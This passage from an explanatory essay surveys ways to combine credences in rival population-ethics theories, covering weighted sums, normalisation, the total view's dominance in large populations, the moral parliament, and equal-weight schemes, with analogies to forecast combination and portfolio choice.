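### When a sum doesn't compromise

Although Y looks like a compromise, a weighted sum often favours an extreme. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is giving away a fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory that values each dollar for deworming pills five times as highly as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory that says the reverse. If d per cent of her money goes to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

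0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This rises steadily with d, so she should give everything to deworming. She should do the same with 50.1% credence in the first theory, even though each extra percentage point would then add only 0.008. There is never a reason to stop partway if each dollar adds as much value as the one before.

The same thing would happen with Armstrong's three theories if each favoured a different project, returns were constant, and spending the whole fund on a project scored 1 on the theory that favoured it and 0 on the other two. The total view's project would get all the money with 45 of the hundred answers, as it does under rounding.

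*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) presents this as a problem about a robot. The robot starts between a left square and a right square, and each turn it moves one square or stays put. One possible reward gives it 1 point for every turn on the left, and the other gives it 1 point for every turn on the right. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to the left reward being correct and 49.9% to the right, and it can't learn more. It maximises its expected reward by going left and staying there for ever.

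Armstrong argues that someone who cared only about the right reward would accept this policy before learning the probabilities, even though ignoring the right reward over a difference of 0.2 percentage points seems wrong. Suppose this person knows only that the right reward is equally likely to be the more or the less probable one. If the robot always pursues the more probable reward, there is an even chance that it earns a point on the right on almost every turn, which averages about half a point per turn. A robot that keeps crossing between the two ends spends half its turns in the middle and only a quarter on the right, so it averages a quarter of a point.

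The person would object after learning that the right reward is the one with 49.9% probability, but Armstrong's claim is only about the moment before that. His argument also doesn't favour the more probable reward. As he notes, pursuing the less probable one, or one picked at random, would look just as good in advance. His argument supports committing to one end to avoid the loss from going back and forth.

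The assumption of equal prospects is doubtful for the population theories. Armstrong warns that it fails when the process that sets the weights penalises complicated goals. A short introduction to population ethics can explain the total view in one sentence, while the compromise needs a rank order and a discount factor. A supporter of the compromise might therefore expect it to get fewer answers than it deserves, and refuse to agree in advance that the theory with the largest weight should be given all the weight.

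Armstrong then adds two squares to the robot's world. One is worth 0.7 on the left reward and 0.5 on the right, and the other is worth 0.5 and 0.7. The expected values per turn are now:

| Square | Left reward (50.1%) | Right reward (49.9%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.499 |
| Shared, leaning left | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.600 |
| Shared, leaning right | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.600 |

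The robot goes to the shared square that leans left, which scores 0.0004 higher than the other. It would go to the far left instead only if the probability of the left reward rose above 62.5%. The sum now produces a compromise because one is available that offers a good trade-off.

In a harsher version, one square is worth 1.5 on the left reward and −0.1 on the right, and another has these values reversed. The robot chooses the square that is bad for the right reward, which has an expected value of 0.70. Here too, someone who cared only about the right reward would have accepted the policy in advance, since it offered an even chance of 1.5.

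### The shape of the frontier

We can see why these cases differ by plotting each option as a point, with its score on one theory on the horizontal axis and its score on the other on the vertical axis. The Pareto frontier is the set of options where neither score can be raised without lowering the other. Options with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The option with the largest sum is the last one this line touches as it moves outwards with its slope fixed.

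If the frontier bulges outwards, the line can touch it between its ends, and a small change in the weights usually moves the choice only a little. If the frontier is straight, the line touches it at one end or the other, unless the two have the same slope, in which case every option on the frontier ties. An option that lies inside the straight line between two others cannot win under any weights.

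Newberry and Ord regard this as a defect of expected choiceworthiness. Suppose that one extreme option scores 1 on the first theory and 0.1 on the second, and another has the opposite scores. A middle option that scores 0.5 on both theories loses whatever the weights are, although many people would choose it. A middle option that scores 0.6 on both wins only if each theory has between about 44% and 56% of the weight.

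The four populations contain both shapes. On the total and compromise theories, Y scores 0.800 and 0.786. A gamble between X and Z that matched Y's score on the total view would score only 0.3 on the compromise, so Y lies well outside the line between them. But on the total and average views, X and Y lie inside the line between W and Z. If we added only those two theories, we would never choose X or Y. We would choose W when the average view had more weight and Z when the total view did. A different normalisation wouldn't change this, because stretching either axis leaves X and Y inside the line. Y wins the sum of all three theories only because 40 of the answers endorse a compromise theory.

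### Mixing theories and examples

In January 2019, before presenting the 45-15-40 case, Armstrong considered a more complex mixture. He imagined a person with a vague preference for total utilitarianism, some egalitarian preferences, a liking for simple models, and many examples of good and bad outcomes from history and fiction. An AI predicts that this person would accept the mere addition argument but recoil from the repugnant conclusion, and from a version of it in which barely good lives make up for terrible ones.

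Armstrong combines these preferences in three steps. The total view keeps its own weight and gets part of the weight on simplicity, because the mere addition argument is simple but works only for someone with total utilitarian preferences. How much it gets depends on how strongly the person holds the total view compared with the egalitarian one. The AI then finds the theory that best fits the person's examples, which is mostly prioritarianism with some complications. Finally, it normalises the three utility functions and adds them.

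He expects the combined theory to favour worlds with both high total welfare and high equality. It would allow slightly more inequality in return for a large gain in total welfare or a gain for the worst-off, and would mainly rule out worlds that maximise one factor and minimise the others. He reasons that the three weights are comparable, but that isn't enough, since the robot's weights were almost identical and it still never visited the right square. His prediction also requires a bulging frontier, which seems plausible for welfare and equality because a society can often gain a lot of one by giving up a little of the other.

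Armstrong points out that many of his choices could have gone differently. He counted the mere addition argument in favor of the total view because it sounds persuasive even to people who should reject it on balance. If he had tested it against the egalitarian preferences or the examples, it would have failed, and the total view would have gained nothing from it. The result also depends on the order in which the person meets the arguments.

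A commenter doubted that keeping many weak preferences in a sum would prevent a disaster. If a thousand preferences are each meant to give scores between 0 and 1, but an error in defining one of them gives a world full of paperclips a score of a million, the sum will favour the paperclips. Even without an error, if each preference gains at a constant rate from the resources it receives, the AI will spend everything on one of them. Armstrong agreed and said a smooth minimum would handle this problem better than a sum.

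### A world of smiles

Later in 2019 Armstrong built a smaller model that shows exactly where a sum switches. A world has a hundred people, and n of them are smiling. On the first preference, more smiles are always better. On the second, it is creepy when almost everyone smiles. He writes these as:

U₁ = 2n − 100

U₂ = 2 × min(94 − n, 0)

The second function is 0 up to 94 smiles, then falls by 2 for each additional smile. Armstrong normalises with mean-max over the 101 possible worlds, which gives a divisor of 100 for the first function and 42/101 (about 0.42) for the second. Beyond 94, each extra smile adds 0.02 to the first normalised function and subtracts about 4.81 from the second.

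If the first preference has a weight of 1, the two effects cancel when the second preference's weight is 21/5050, or about 0.004. Above that weight the best world has 94 smiles, and below it the best world has 100. At that weight, all worlds with 94 to 100 smiles tie. No weight makes a world with 97 smiles the unique best choice, because the frontier is straight between 94 and 100.

The threshold is so low because the second preference gives most worlds its top score, and mean-max greatly stretches scores with that pattern. With min-max the threshold would be 0.06, about 14 times as high. A person who found universal smiling slightly creepy, with a weight of 0.01, would get 94 smiles under mean-max and 100 under min-max.

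Armstrong also reverses both preferences, so that smiles are bad but near-universal smiling is good. With equal weights, the best world then has no smiles. If the weight on the second preference rises above 585/303, or about 1.93, the optimum jumps from 0 to 100. The reversed pair has no sensible compromise like the original pair's optimum at 94. Armstrong suggests extending the model to population ethics, with the total view as the first preference and the average view, or a dislike of worlds where everyone has very low welfare, as the second.

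### Dividing resources in proportion

The weights could also determine how resources are divided among the theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this proportionality. Someone with 60% credence in a theory would spend 60% of their resources as that theory recommends, so Jane would give 60% of her fortune to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, already does something similar by dividing money between "worldviews" that differ on moral and factual questions.

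On Armstrong's weights, we would spend 45% of a budget according to the total view, 15% according to the average view and 40% according to the compromise. This division suits the frequency reading fairly well, because each of the hundred answers determines how a hundredth of the money is spent and no answer has to be correct. But dividing a budget gives no guidance when the choice is between W, X, Y and Z as whole outcomes, because nobody can bring about 45% of Z and 40% of X if only one population will exist.

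Even when the resource can be divided, the results may be poor. Suppose a planner has a hundred sites, each able to support a copy of W, X, Y or Z. The total view recommends Z for every site, and the average view recommends W. The compromise theory also recommends W at this scale, because its effective headcount can't go above 100. A proportional planner would therefore put Z on 45 sites and W on 55.

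| Plan | Total | Average | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 sites with Z, 55 with W | 167,500 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Y on every site | 220,000 | 11 | 1,100 |

Putting Y everywhere is better on all three theories. Each theory applies to the whole population, so the 112,500 people at welfare 1 on the total view's sites make the outcome much worse on the other two.

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a simpler case of this kind. Jane is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. If she splits her savings between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, the two cancel out. Both theories rank buying bed nets against malaria above this split, though neither ranks it first.

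Their solution is to let the theories' imaginary representatives trade. Each representative owns a proportional share of the resources, and a deal goes ahead only if everyone involved does better than by acting separately. A rule by the mathematician John Nash selects among these deals. It multiplies together each side's gain over what it would get without a deal and picks the option with the largest product. Doubling one theory's scores doubles every product, so the choice doesn't change and the theories need no common scale.

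### Drawing lots and the moral parliament

An outcome that can't be divided can still be chosen by lottery. The random dictator that Armstrong used to set a scale could also be used to make the decision, by drawing one of the hundred answers at random and following it. Z then has a 45% chance, X 40%, W 15% and Y none. Each answer has an equal chance of being followed, but the person may end up with an outcome that most of their answers rank last.

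The draw is also inefficient. Its expected min-max scores are 0.58 on the total view, 0.27 on the average view and 0.52 on the compromise. A gamble with a four-in-five chance of Y and a one-in-five chance of W has expected scores of 0.64, 0.28 and 0.79, so it does better on all three theories.

Newberry and Ord use the draw as a threat to encourage compromise in their version of Bostrom's moral parliament. Delegates are assigned to theories in proportion to credence, and before voting they can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises. The delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real delegates would soon discover the deception, but these are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they never do.

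With 45, 15 and 40 delegates, the parliament would probably choose Y. If nobody makes a deal, the total view's delegates expect 0.58 and the compromise theory's delegates expect 0.52, each on their own theory's scale. If these two groups agree to vote for Y while the average view's delegates vote for W, the total view's delegates expect 0.68 and the compromise theory's delegates expect 0.79. The average view's delegates lose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.24, but neither of the other groups would do better by joining them. Y wins with 85 votes, whereas a simple count without negotiation would have elected Z with 45.

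The parliament therefore reaches the same result as the weighted sum here, without comparing scores across theories. Splitting the total view into two versions wouldn't matter either, because the same 45 delegates would still have the same reasons to vote for Y. Newberry and Ord note that a weighted sum can be described as a parliament in which delegates honestly score every option, no one negotiates and the highest total wins. Min-max normalisation corresponds to requiring each delegate to give their worst option 0 and their best option 1.

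The parliament's drawback is inconsistency. If it considers decisions one at a time, it can produce cycles, as narrow normalisation does, and make a series of choices that is worse according to every theory than another available series. A theory's delegates can't concede a decision they consider trivial in return for winning a later one they consider vital. Considering every decision together would solve this, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that such problems lead people back towards expected choiceworthiness.

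## What large populations do to a weighted sum

Armstrong gives a simple example of overpowering, in which a theory's large scores outweigh its small weight. Someone has 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view, and can create either one person at welfare 2 or a thousand people at welfare 1 in an otherwise empty universe. If we weight the raw scores by credence and add them, the single person gets 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2, and the thousand people get 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. The weighted sum therefore favors the thousand people, although the average view, which has 99% of the credence, ranks them lower.

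Let the larger population have N people. Its sum is 0.99 + 0.01N, which exceeds 2 once N is greater than 101, so the choice switches there. For any credence p above zero in the total view, the choice switches at N = 1 + 1/p. With a credence of one in a million, that is just over a million people.

Armstrong then adds a theory he calls exponential utilitarianism, which multiplies average welfare by two to the power of the population. He gives it a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent, taken from the total view's share, and adds a third option of ten thousand people at welfare 0.000001. The average and total views both rank this option last, but its value under exponential utilitarianism is about 2 × 10³⁰⁰⁴. Multiplying by the credence still leaves about 2 × 10²⁹⁰², so the third option ranks first in the weighted sum.

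Weights based on frequencies partly avoid this problem. None of the hundred answers endorses exponential utilitarianism, so its weight is zero, whereas someone who uses credences as weights may struggle to justify giving any coherent theory a credence of exactly zero. But frequencies don't limit the influence of the total view, which 45 of the answers endorse.

### Why the total view wins in large populations

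In 2017 Greaves and Ord showed that the same thing happens across a wide range of theories and decisions. They consider someone who maximises expected value and divides their credence among the total view, the average view, variable value theories and two person-affecting views. The person-affecting views are presentism, which counts only past and present people, and necessitarianism, which counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. In each of the three kinds of decision they analyse, the combined ranking agrees with the total view once the population is large enough, and further increases in population never reverse this. The result holds for any credence in the total view above zero and any fixed exchange rates between the theories.

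This is because the total view multiplies average welfare by the number of people, which has no upper limit. The average view always multiplies it by 1, and variable value theories multiply it by a number that levels off as the population grows. Person-affecting views also add up welfare, but only over a group that doesn't grow when we create more people.

The simplest decision is whether to add one person. Suppose n people have an average welfare of 100, and the newcomer would have 10. The total view counts the addition as a gain of 10, whatever n is. The average view counts it as a loss of 90/(n + 1), which is 8.2 when n is 10 but less than a ten-millionth when n is a billion. With 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, the raw sum favours adding the person once n is above 890. Multiplying the average view's scores by a million only raises that threshold to about 891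 million.

Variable value theories rest on the intuition that an extra life of below-average quality improves a small world but makes a large one worse. A weighted sum of the total and average views reverses this pattern, because it is more likely to imply that the extra life makes the world worse when the world is small.

This result doesn't hold for Armstrong's compromise theory, which isn't on Greaves and Ord's list. They say they have no proof that the total view outweighs every plausible theory in large populations. If everyone else is at 100 and g is 0.99, the existing score V approaches 10,000 as the population grows. A newcomer at 10 goes to the front of the line and changes the score by 10 − 0.01V, which approaches −90 instead of zero. With raw scores and weights of 45-15-40, adding the newcomer to a very large population changes the sum by about 0.45 × 10 − 0.40 × 90 = −31.5, so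 the mixture rejects the newcomer, and would still do so if the population were even larger.

Under weights of 45-15-40, the total view eventually decides the other two cases, provided individual welfare has a limit. In the first, a policy would slightly raise the welfare of people alive today but add a small risk of human extinction. The total view's expected loss from extinction grows in proportion to the number of future people, while any listed theory that favours the policy does so by a limited amount. In the second, people make a sacrifice so that humanity can settle other planets. Every extra planet with decent lives adds the same amount to total welfare, while the rival theories count against the sacrifice by only a limited amount. The limit on individual welfare also limits the compromise theory's scores.

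### How large is large enough?

Greaves and Ord estimate whether real decisions involve enough people. For simplicity, they consider someone undecided between the total view and a person-affecting view, and assume that both views place the same value on a change in an existing person's welfare.

In the extinction example, they suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people per century. The present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If one generation's lifetime welfare is the unit, the present generation gives up 0.001, and the expected gain is 10,000 future generations divided by 100,000, or 0.1. The total view therefore favours the sacrifice by 0.099, 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it. The weighted sum favours the sacrifice if credence in the total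 view is more than about 1% of credence in the person-affecting view.

They suppose that settlement adds 100,000 planets that each last 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. This comes to ten million generations' worth of welfare. Settling them lowers the present generation's welfare by 10%, so the ratio of gain to loss is about 100 million to one. It would still be about 49 to one with only ten settlements that each lasted a thousand years.

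These ratios depend on the shared unit. Greaves and Ord say that structural rules such as min-max make it much harder for the total view to dominate, and that the result then depends on which rule we choose and which options it covers.

### Critical levels

The theory that wins in large populations may also be a relative of the total view. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount c from each person's welfare before adding:

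Score = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c)

Adding a person with welfare above c improves the outcome, and adding a person with welfare below c makes it worse, even if that person's life is worth living. The total view is the special case where c is zero. In every view in this family, the thousandth extra person counts as much as the first, so scores can also rise or fall without limit.

Someone with credence in several of these views will choose as if all that credence were in a single view with the credence-weighted average of their critical levels. For example, 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of 10 together contribute 0.4T + 0.1(T − 10n) = 0.5(T − 2n) to the weighted sum, where T is total welfare and n is the number of people. This is the same as 50% credence in one view with a critical level of 2. On that view, population Z scores −2,500, and adding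 more people at welfare 1 would make it worse.

Greaves and Ord doubt that this changes much in practice, because they expect future lives to be well above the averaged level. But if the extra lives would be mediocre, or if the person has a lot of credence in very high critical levels, the mixture could rank a larger population as worse even when most of the other theories rank it as better.

### A repugnant conclusion for mixtures

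The mixture also inherits a form of the repugnant conclusion. Suppose someone with 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view compares ten billion people at welfare 100 with N people at welfare 1. If they weight the raw scores by credence and add them, they should choose the second population once N exceeds one trillion plus 9,801. The total view alone requires N to exceed one trillion, so the average view adds only 9,801 people to the threshold despite its 99% share. Multiplying the average view's scores by a billion raises the threshold to about 10.8 trillion, but a large enough population at welfare 1 still scores higher.

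Greaves and Ord point out that the conclusion is strictly weaker when the mixture includes critical-level views. Lives in the better population must then be slightly above the averaged critical level, which may be higher than the level of a life barely worth living. They admit that this won't reassure many people, since the averaged level may be very close to zero.

They also argue that the repugnant conclusion is easier to accept for a mixture than for the total view. The smaller, happier population is modestly better according to most other theories, while the huge one is better according to the total view by an amount that grows with its size. A person can therefore think the repugnant conclusion is probably false but still choose the huge population because so much would be at stake if it were true.

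Greaves and Ord accept that such results sometimes count against a method like the expected-value approach. They think a method is at fault if it lets a minuscule credence that setting cats on fire is wonderful determine what someone does. They compare this with Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises any reward you name. As long as you have some credence that he can deliver, a large enough promise gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. Something seems to go wrong when tiny probabilities are combined with enormous stakes. But we still keep our home insurance, although the chance of ever making a claim may be well under 1%.

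Greaves and Ord think the decisions about extinction and settlement are more like insurance. An honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the total and critical-level views, and following those views in these decisions overrides only mild preferences. The repugnant conclusion for mixtures is more like the mugging, because it follows from any credence above zero and many people find it abhorrent. They therefore see a case for changing how expected value treats extremely small probabilities and keeping the rest of the approach. They also think rejecting the approach entirely would not be unreasonable, though few worked-out alternatives exist.

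That change would not help Armstrong's person, who endorses the total view 45% of the time. The comparison with insurance also works only on the credence reading, because on the fuzzy reading the total view can't turn out to be true.

### Rescaling for each decision

Normalising within each decision stops the total view from dominating. In Armstrong's first example, whenever N is more than 2, min-max normalisation gives the single person a score of 1 on the average view and 0 on the total view, and gives the N people the reverse. The weighted sums are then 0.99 for the single person and 0.01 for the N people, so the ranking follows the average view. Normalising also handles exponential utilitarianism. With all three options available, the sum is about 0.99 for the single person, about 0.505 for the thousand people and close to zero for the ten thousand.

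But the sums for the first two options are the same whether N is three or a trillion, and they stay the same if the trillion people have welfare 1.999 instead of 1. Choosing the larger population would then lower average welfare by only 0.001 and raise total welfare by nearly two trillion, yet the single-person option still has the higher sum, 0.99 to 0.01. Narrow normalisation therefore ignores the stakes, and sensitivity to stakes is one of the main reasons for preferring a weighted sum to rounding.

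A fixed scale reflects how much is at stake, but it lets population size dominate the sum again, as happened with population V when we kept the min-max scale for W, X, Y and Z. On that scale, a large population of N people at welfare 1 scores (N − 1,000)/1,500 on the total view and almost exactly 0 on the other two theories. With weights of 45-15-40, its weighted sum exceeds Y's once N reaches about 3,300. If only one answer in a hundred endorsed the total view, N would have to be larger, but any N above 151,000 would certainly be enough, because none of the original four populations can have a sum above 1. We can't avoid this by fixing the scale over all possible populations, because min-max scaling requires a maximum and total welfare has none.

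### People unaffected by the choice

Armstrong's example assumes an otherwise empty universe, and existing people can change the result. If two other people already exist at welfare 0, creating the single person at 2 gives an average of 0.67, while creating the thousand people at 1 gives an average of 0.998. The average view now agrees with the total view in favouring the thousand people, so the choice no longer depends on how the two views are weighted.

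Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a general version of this. Suppose B people exist whatever we choose, with average welfare c, and we can add a group of n people with total welfare T. The average for everyone is

(T + cB) / (n + B) = c + (T − cn) / (n + B)

The first term is the same for every option. The numerator T − cn is the group's score on a critical-level view with critical level c. When B is much larger than any group we could add, the denominators are almost equal, so the average view ranks the groups almost exactly as that critical-level view does.

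The formula also shows how large the background must be for the average view to match the critical-level ranking. Suppose one group has n₁ people and a critical-level score of V₁, and another has n₂ people and a lower score of V₂. The average view also ranks the first group higher when the background size B is greater than (n₁V₂ − n₂V₁)/(V₁ − V₂). For the four populations with a background at welfare 0, the average view ranks Z above Y once the background exceeds about 16,700 people, and its whole ranking then matches the total view's.

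With 20,000 people in the background, the average view can favour any of the four populations, depending on the background's average welfare. The table gives the critical-level scores.

| Background average | W | X | Y | Z | Average view's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,200 | 2,500 | Z |
| 1 | 990 | 1,450 | 2,000 | 0 | Y |
| 10 | 900 | 1,000 | 200 | −22,500 | X |
| 50 | 500 | −1,000 | −7,800 | −122,500 | W |

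The conflict between the total and average views therefore disappears only if the background's average is close enough to zero. If that average is 50, the average view still ranks the four in the opposite order to the total view.

Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background is very large. They estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with about 10¹⁰ people alive today. Counting each animal for less because of its smaller brain and shorter life reduces the total to about 10¹³. Most of these animals were small and died young, so their average welfare may be close to zero and could well be negative. If the background consists mainly of advanced alien civilisations, nobody knows what the average is.

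They also apply this calculation to extinction risk. In their example, ten billion people live at welfare 1, 10¹⁷ future people would live at welfare 2, and the background average is 0. The table shows how much of its welfare the present generation should give up, on the average view, to reduce the risk of losing that future by one in a billion.

| Size of background | Sacrifice worth making |
|---|---|
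| None | 0.0000002% |
| 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁰ | 2% |

The total view also gives about 2%. With the middle figure, the average view justifies a much larger sacrifice than it would in an empty universe, but still only a small fraction of what the total view would justify.

Supporters of the average view might not welcome this, because with a large background population at welfare levels near zero, their theory ranks adding 2,500 people at level 1 above adding ten at level 100. That is very close to the conclusion they hoped to avoid. Others could also exploit their theory. Tarsney and Thomas imagine total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy who create vast numbers of animals with almost neutral lives and send us proof. If we followed the average view, we would then have to act much like total utilitarians.

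One response is to count only people in our causal future, much as Armstrong suggested ignoring people whom no decision can affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this can lead people with identical values to act against each other. Suppose Ann first creates either someone at 0, who will die before Ben's decision, or someone at −1, who will live after it. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that person and creates the one at 6, so the average by Ann's count is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben creates the three at 5 to dilute the bad life, and the average by her count is 3.5. Ann therefore creates the worse life, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

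A large background affects the compromise theory differently. Tarsney and Thomas show that when the background is large and varied, rank-discounting comes to give the worse-off absolute priority. Even without much variety, the effect can be extreme. With g at 0.99 and 1,200 people already at welfare 100, adding two people at 99 scores higher than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. One point for the worse-off newcomer outweighs 901 points for the other, because the person at 1,000 ranks after all 1,200 existing people and so gets very little weight.

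Suppose that a very large background includes people at levels below, between and above those of the four populations, with enough bad lives to bring its average down to zero. The average view then ranks the four Z, Y, X, W from best to worst, as the total view does. The compromise theory ranks X first when there is no background. With this background, it ranks them W, X, Y, Z, the same order that the average view gives when there is no background.

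## Giving the theories equal weight

Armstrong's third procedure gives every major theory the same weight in the sum, so the total, average and compromise views get a third each. With min-max scores, the sums are 0.596 for W, 0.562 for Y, 0.542 for X and 0.333 for Z.

W, with ten people at welfare 100, therefore wins. The average view ranks it first and has the fewest answers. Its 15 answers now carry as much weight as the total view's 45, so each answer for the average view counts three times as much as one for the total view.

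W's lead is narrow. If the total and compromise theories split the remaining weight equally, the average view must have about 31% of the weight for W to win, only slightly less than the third it has under equal weights.

### Equal weight and equal influence

Theories with equal weight can differ in how much they affect the result. In the comparison between W and Y, the total view favours Y by 0.800, and the average view favours W by 0.899. The compromise theory favours W by only 0.003, so it hardly affects the result even though it has a third of the weight.

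If we leave out the average view, Y wins. If we leave out the compromise theory, W and Z tie for first place. If we leave out the total view, W still wins, so the theory with the most answers makes no difference to the choice. A normalisation meant to give theories equal influence, such as variance, can do so across many possible decisions, but it can't guarantee equal influence in each one.

### Reasons to ignore the counts

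One reason to give the theories equal weight is that the counts may be biased, since whoever wrote the hundred introductions may have made the total view sound better than it is. But if we know the direction of the bias, we should correct for it. Equal weighting always raises the average view's share, even if the introductions were already biased towards that view.

If we don't know the direction, we could rely on the counts less by adding the same number of imaginary answers to each theory. Adding 50 to each turns 45-15-40 into 95-65-90, and Y still wins. W takes the lead only when we add at least 219 to each, which means the imaginary answers outnumber the real ones by more than six to one. If we distrust the counts that much, we should probably improve the introductions and run the simulations again.

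Another reason for equal weights is a principle of indifference, on which we should treat possibilities alike when we have no reason to favour one. That principle suits someone who knows only the names of the three theories. But the person in Armstrong's case has given a hundred answers, and unless those answers are worthless, they are a reason to treat the theories differently.

Armstrong's own reason for equal weights is the fragility of value. A theory with a small weight may have almost no effect on the outcome, even if the counts are perfectly accurate.

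### A family of weightings

Rounding, proportional weights and equal weights are all special cases of one formula. Raise each theory's count to a power a, then divide by the sum of the results so that the weights add up to 1:

Weight of a theory = (its count)ᵃ / (sum of all the counts, each raised to the power a)

When a is 0, every endorsed theory has the same weight. When a is 1, the weights are 45-15-40. As a grows, the weight shifts to the theory with the largest count, and the formula approaches rounding.

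| a | Total | Average | Compromise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | W |
| 0.5 | 39.7% | 22.9% | 37.4% | Y |
| 1 | 45.0% | 15.0% | 40.0% | Y |
| 2 | 52.6% | 5.8% | 41.6% | Y |
| 10 | 76.5% | 0.0% | 23.5% | Y |
| 20 | 91.3% | 0.0% | 8.7% | Z |

W wins when a is below about 0.11, Y wins when a is between about 0.11 and 11.6, and Z wins above that. Rounding needs such a high power to take effect because 45 and 40 are so close. Variance normalisation gives almost the same thresholds. Under mean-max, Y wins from 0 up to about 13.9.

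The best argument for any particular value of a is probably the one for a = 1. Each answer counts equally only at that value, which is also the only one at which splitting a theory leaves its combined weight unchanged. If a is 0.5 and we split the total view's 45 answers into 25 and 20, the two parts together get √25 + √20, or about 9.5, before rescaling, whereas the undivided theory gets √45, or about 6.7.

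A lower value can still make sense if many of the introductions are nearly identical, because we then learn less from the tenth endorsement they produce than from the first. A power between 0 and 1 gives each further endorsement less weight, although removing the near-copies would be more direct. We could also ask the person which value to use, but their answers might vary as much as their answers about population ethics. The choice hardly matters for these four populations, because Y wins over such a wide range of values.

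### Which theories are major?

Armstrong proposes equal weights for the "major options" without saying how many answers make a theory major. Suppose one of the 45 runs had instead ended in endorsement of a critical-level view with a critical level of 2. This view ranks Y first, with min-max scores of 0.809 for W, 0.907 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z. If we give all four theories equal weight, Y beats W by 0.672 to 0.650, so one answer in a hundred has changed the choice. With proportional weights, that theory could add at most 0.01 to any population's sum.

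Without some limit, the result also depends on how many simulations we run. A theory that the person endorses 1% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred independent runs and is almost certain to appear in a thousand. Running more simulations would therefore keep adding rare theories, each with as much weight as the total view.

A cut-off prevents this but causes sudden jumps. With the original 45-15-40 answers, any cut-off up to 15 keeps all three theories, and W wins. A cut-off between 16 and 40 removes the average view, and Y wins. A cut-off between 41 and 45 leaves only the total view, which is the same as rounding, and Z wins. If the cut-off were 15, the average view's weight would fall from a third to zero if it lost a single answer.

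A more gradual rule could let a theory's weight rise with its number of answers, up to a cap. With a cap of 15, the three main theories have equal weights, and a theory with one answer has a fifteenth of the weight of each. W then wins even when the critical-level view is included. A small power a doesn't work as well, because with a at 0.1, a theory with one answer still gets more than two thirds as much weight as a theory with 44.

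The cap still needs a justification, since raising it from 16 to 17 changes the choice from W to Y. But under this rule, one answer no longer moves a theory's weight from zero to a full share.

### Equal weights in prediction

Equal weights often predict surprisingly well, even though they seem to throw away information. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) compared ways of combining facts about people to make predictions about them. Regression chooses the weights that best fit past cases, while an "improper" model uses weights that nobody has optimised, such as equal ones.

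The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 1 would be perfect. The last column shows the correlations for the regression weights on cases that weren't used to choose them.

| Prediction | Judges | Weights fitted to the judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 students, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
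| Grades of the same students, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat regression in three of the four rows. But two of those three rows use the same students, so equal weights beat regression in two of the three data sets.

Regression did better than equal weights in the largest study, which fits Dawes's explanation that regression may need 15 or 20 cases per predictor to do so. The study of patients had about 78 cases per predictor, and the study of grades had nine.

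Economists have found something similar when combining forecasts, which they call the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) gives a leading explanation: estimating the best weights introduces errors of its own. If the best weights are close to equal, those errors can outweigh the gain from not using equal weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that the estimated weights can be further from the best ones than equal weights are.

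But Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the puzzle results from how researchers usually produce and compare combined forecasts. The standard tests often miss a real advantage over equal weights, and more efficient estimation, where feasible, removes this problem.

### Equal weights in investment

Investors face the same choice when they divide money among assets. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 models for choosing a portfolio against putting an equal share into each asset. It compared them on seven datasets by return relative to risk, the certain return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio's uncertain one, and the amount of trading required. No model was consistently better than equal shares.

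Each test used the previous 60 or 120 months of returns to choose a portfolio for the next month, then moved forward a month and repeated this. The researchers calculated from US stock-market data that the standard optimising model would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 with 50.

An example in their 2006 draft, *1/N*, shows why. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. But if an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the model's optimal portfolio puts 635% of the money in that asset, financed by short-selling the other. The one-point error therefore does far more damage than ignoring the estimates and splitting the money equally.

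Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) later qualified the result in *It's All in the Timing*, attributing it largely to a research design that focuses on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. They developed two strategies that trade much less and beat equal shares even with high transaction costs.

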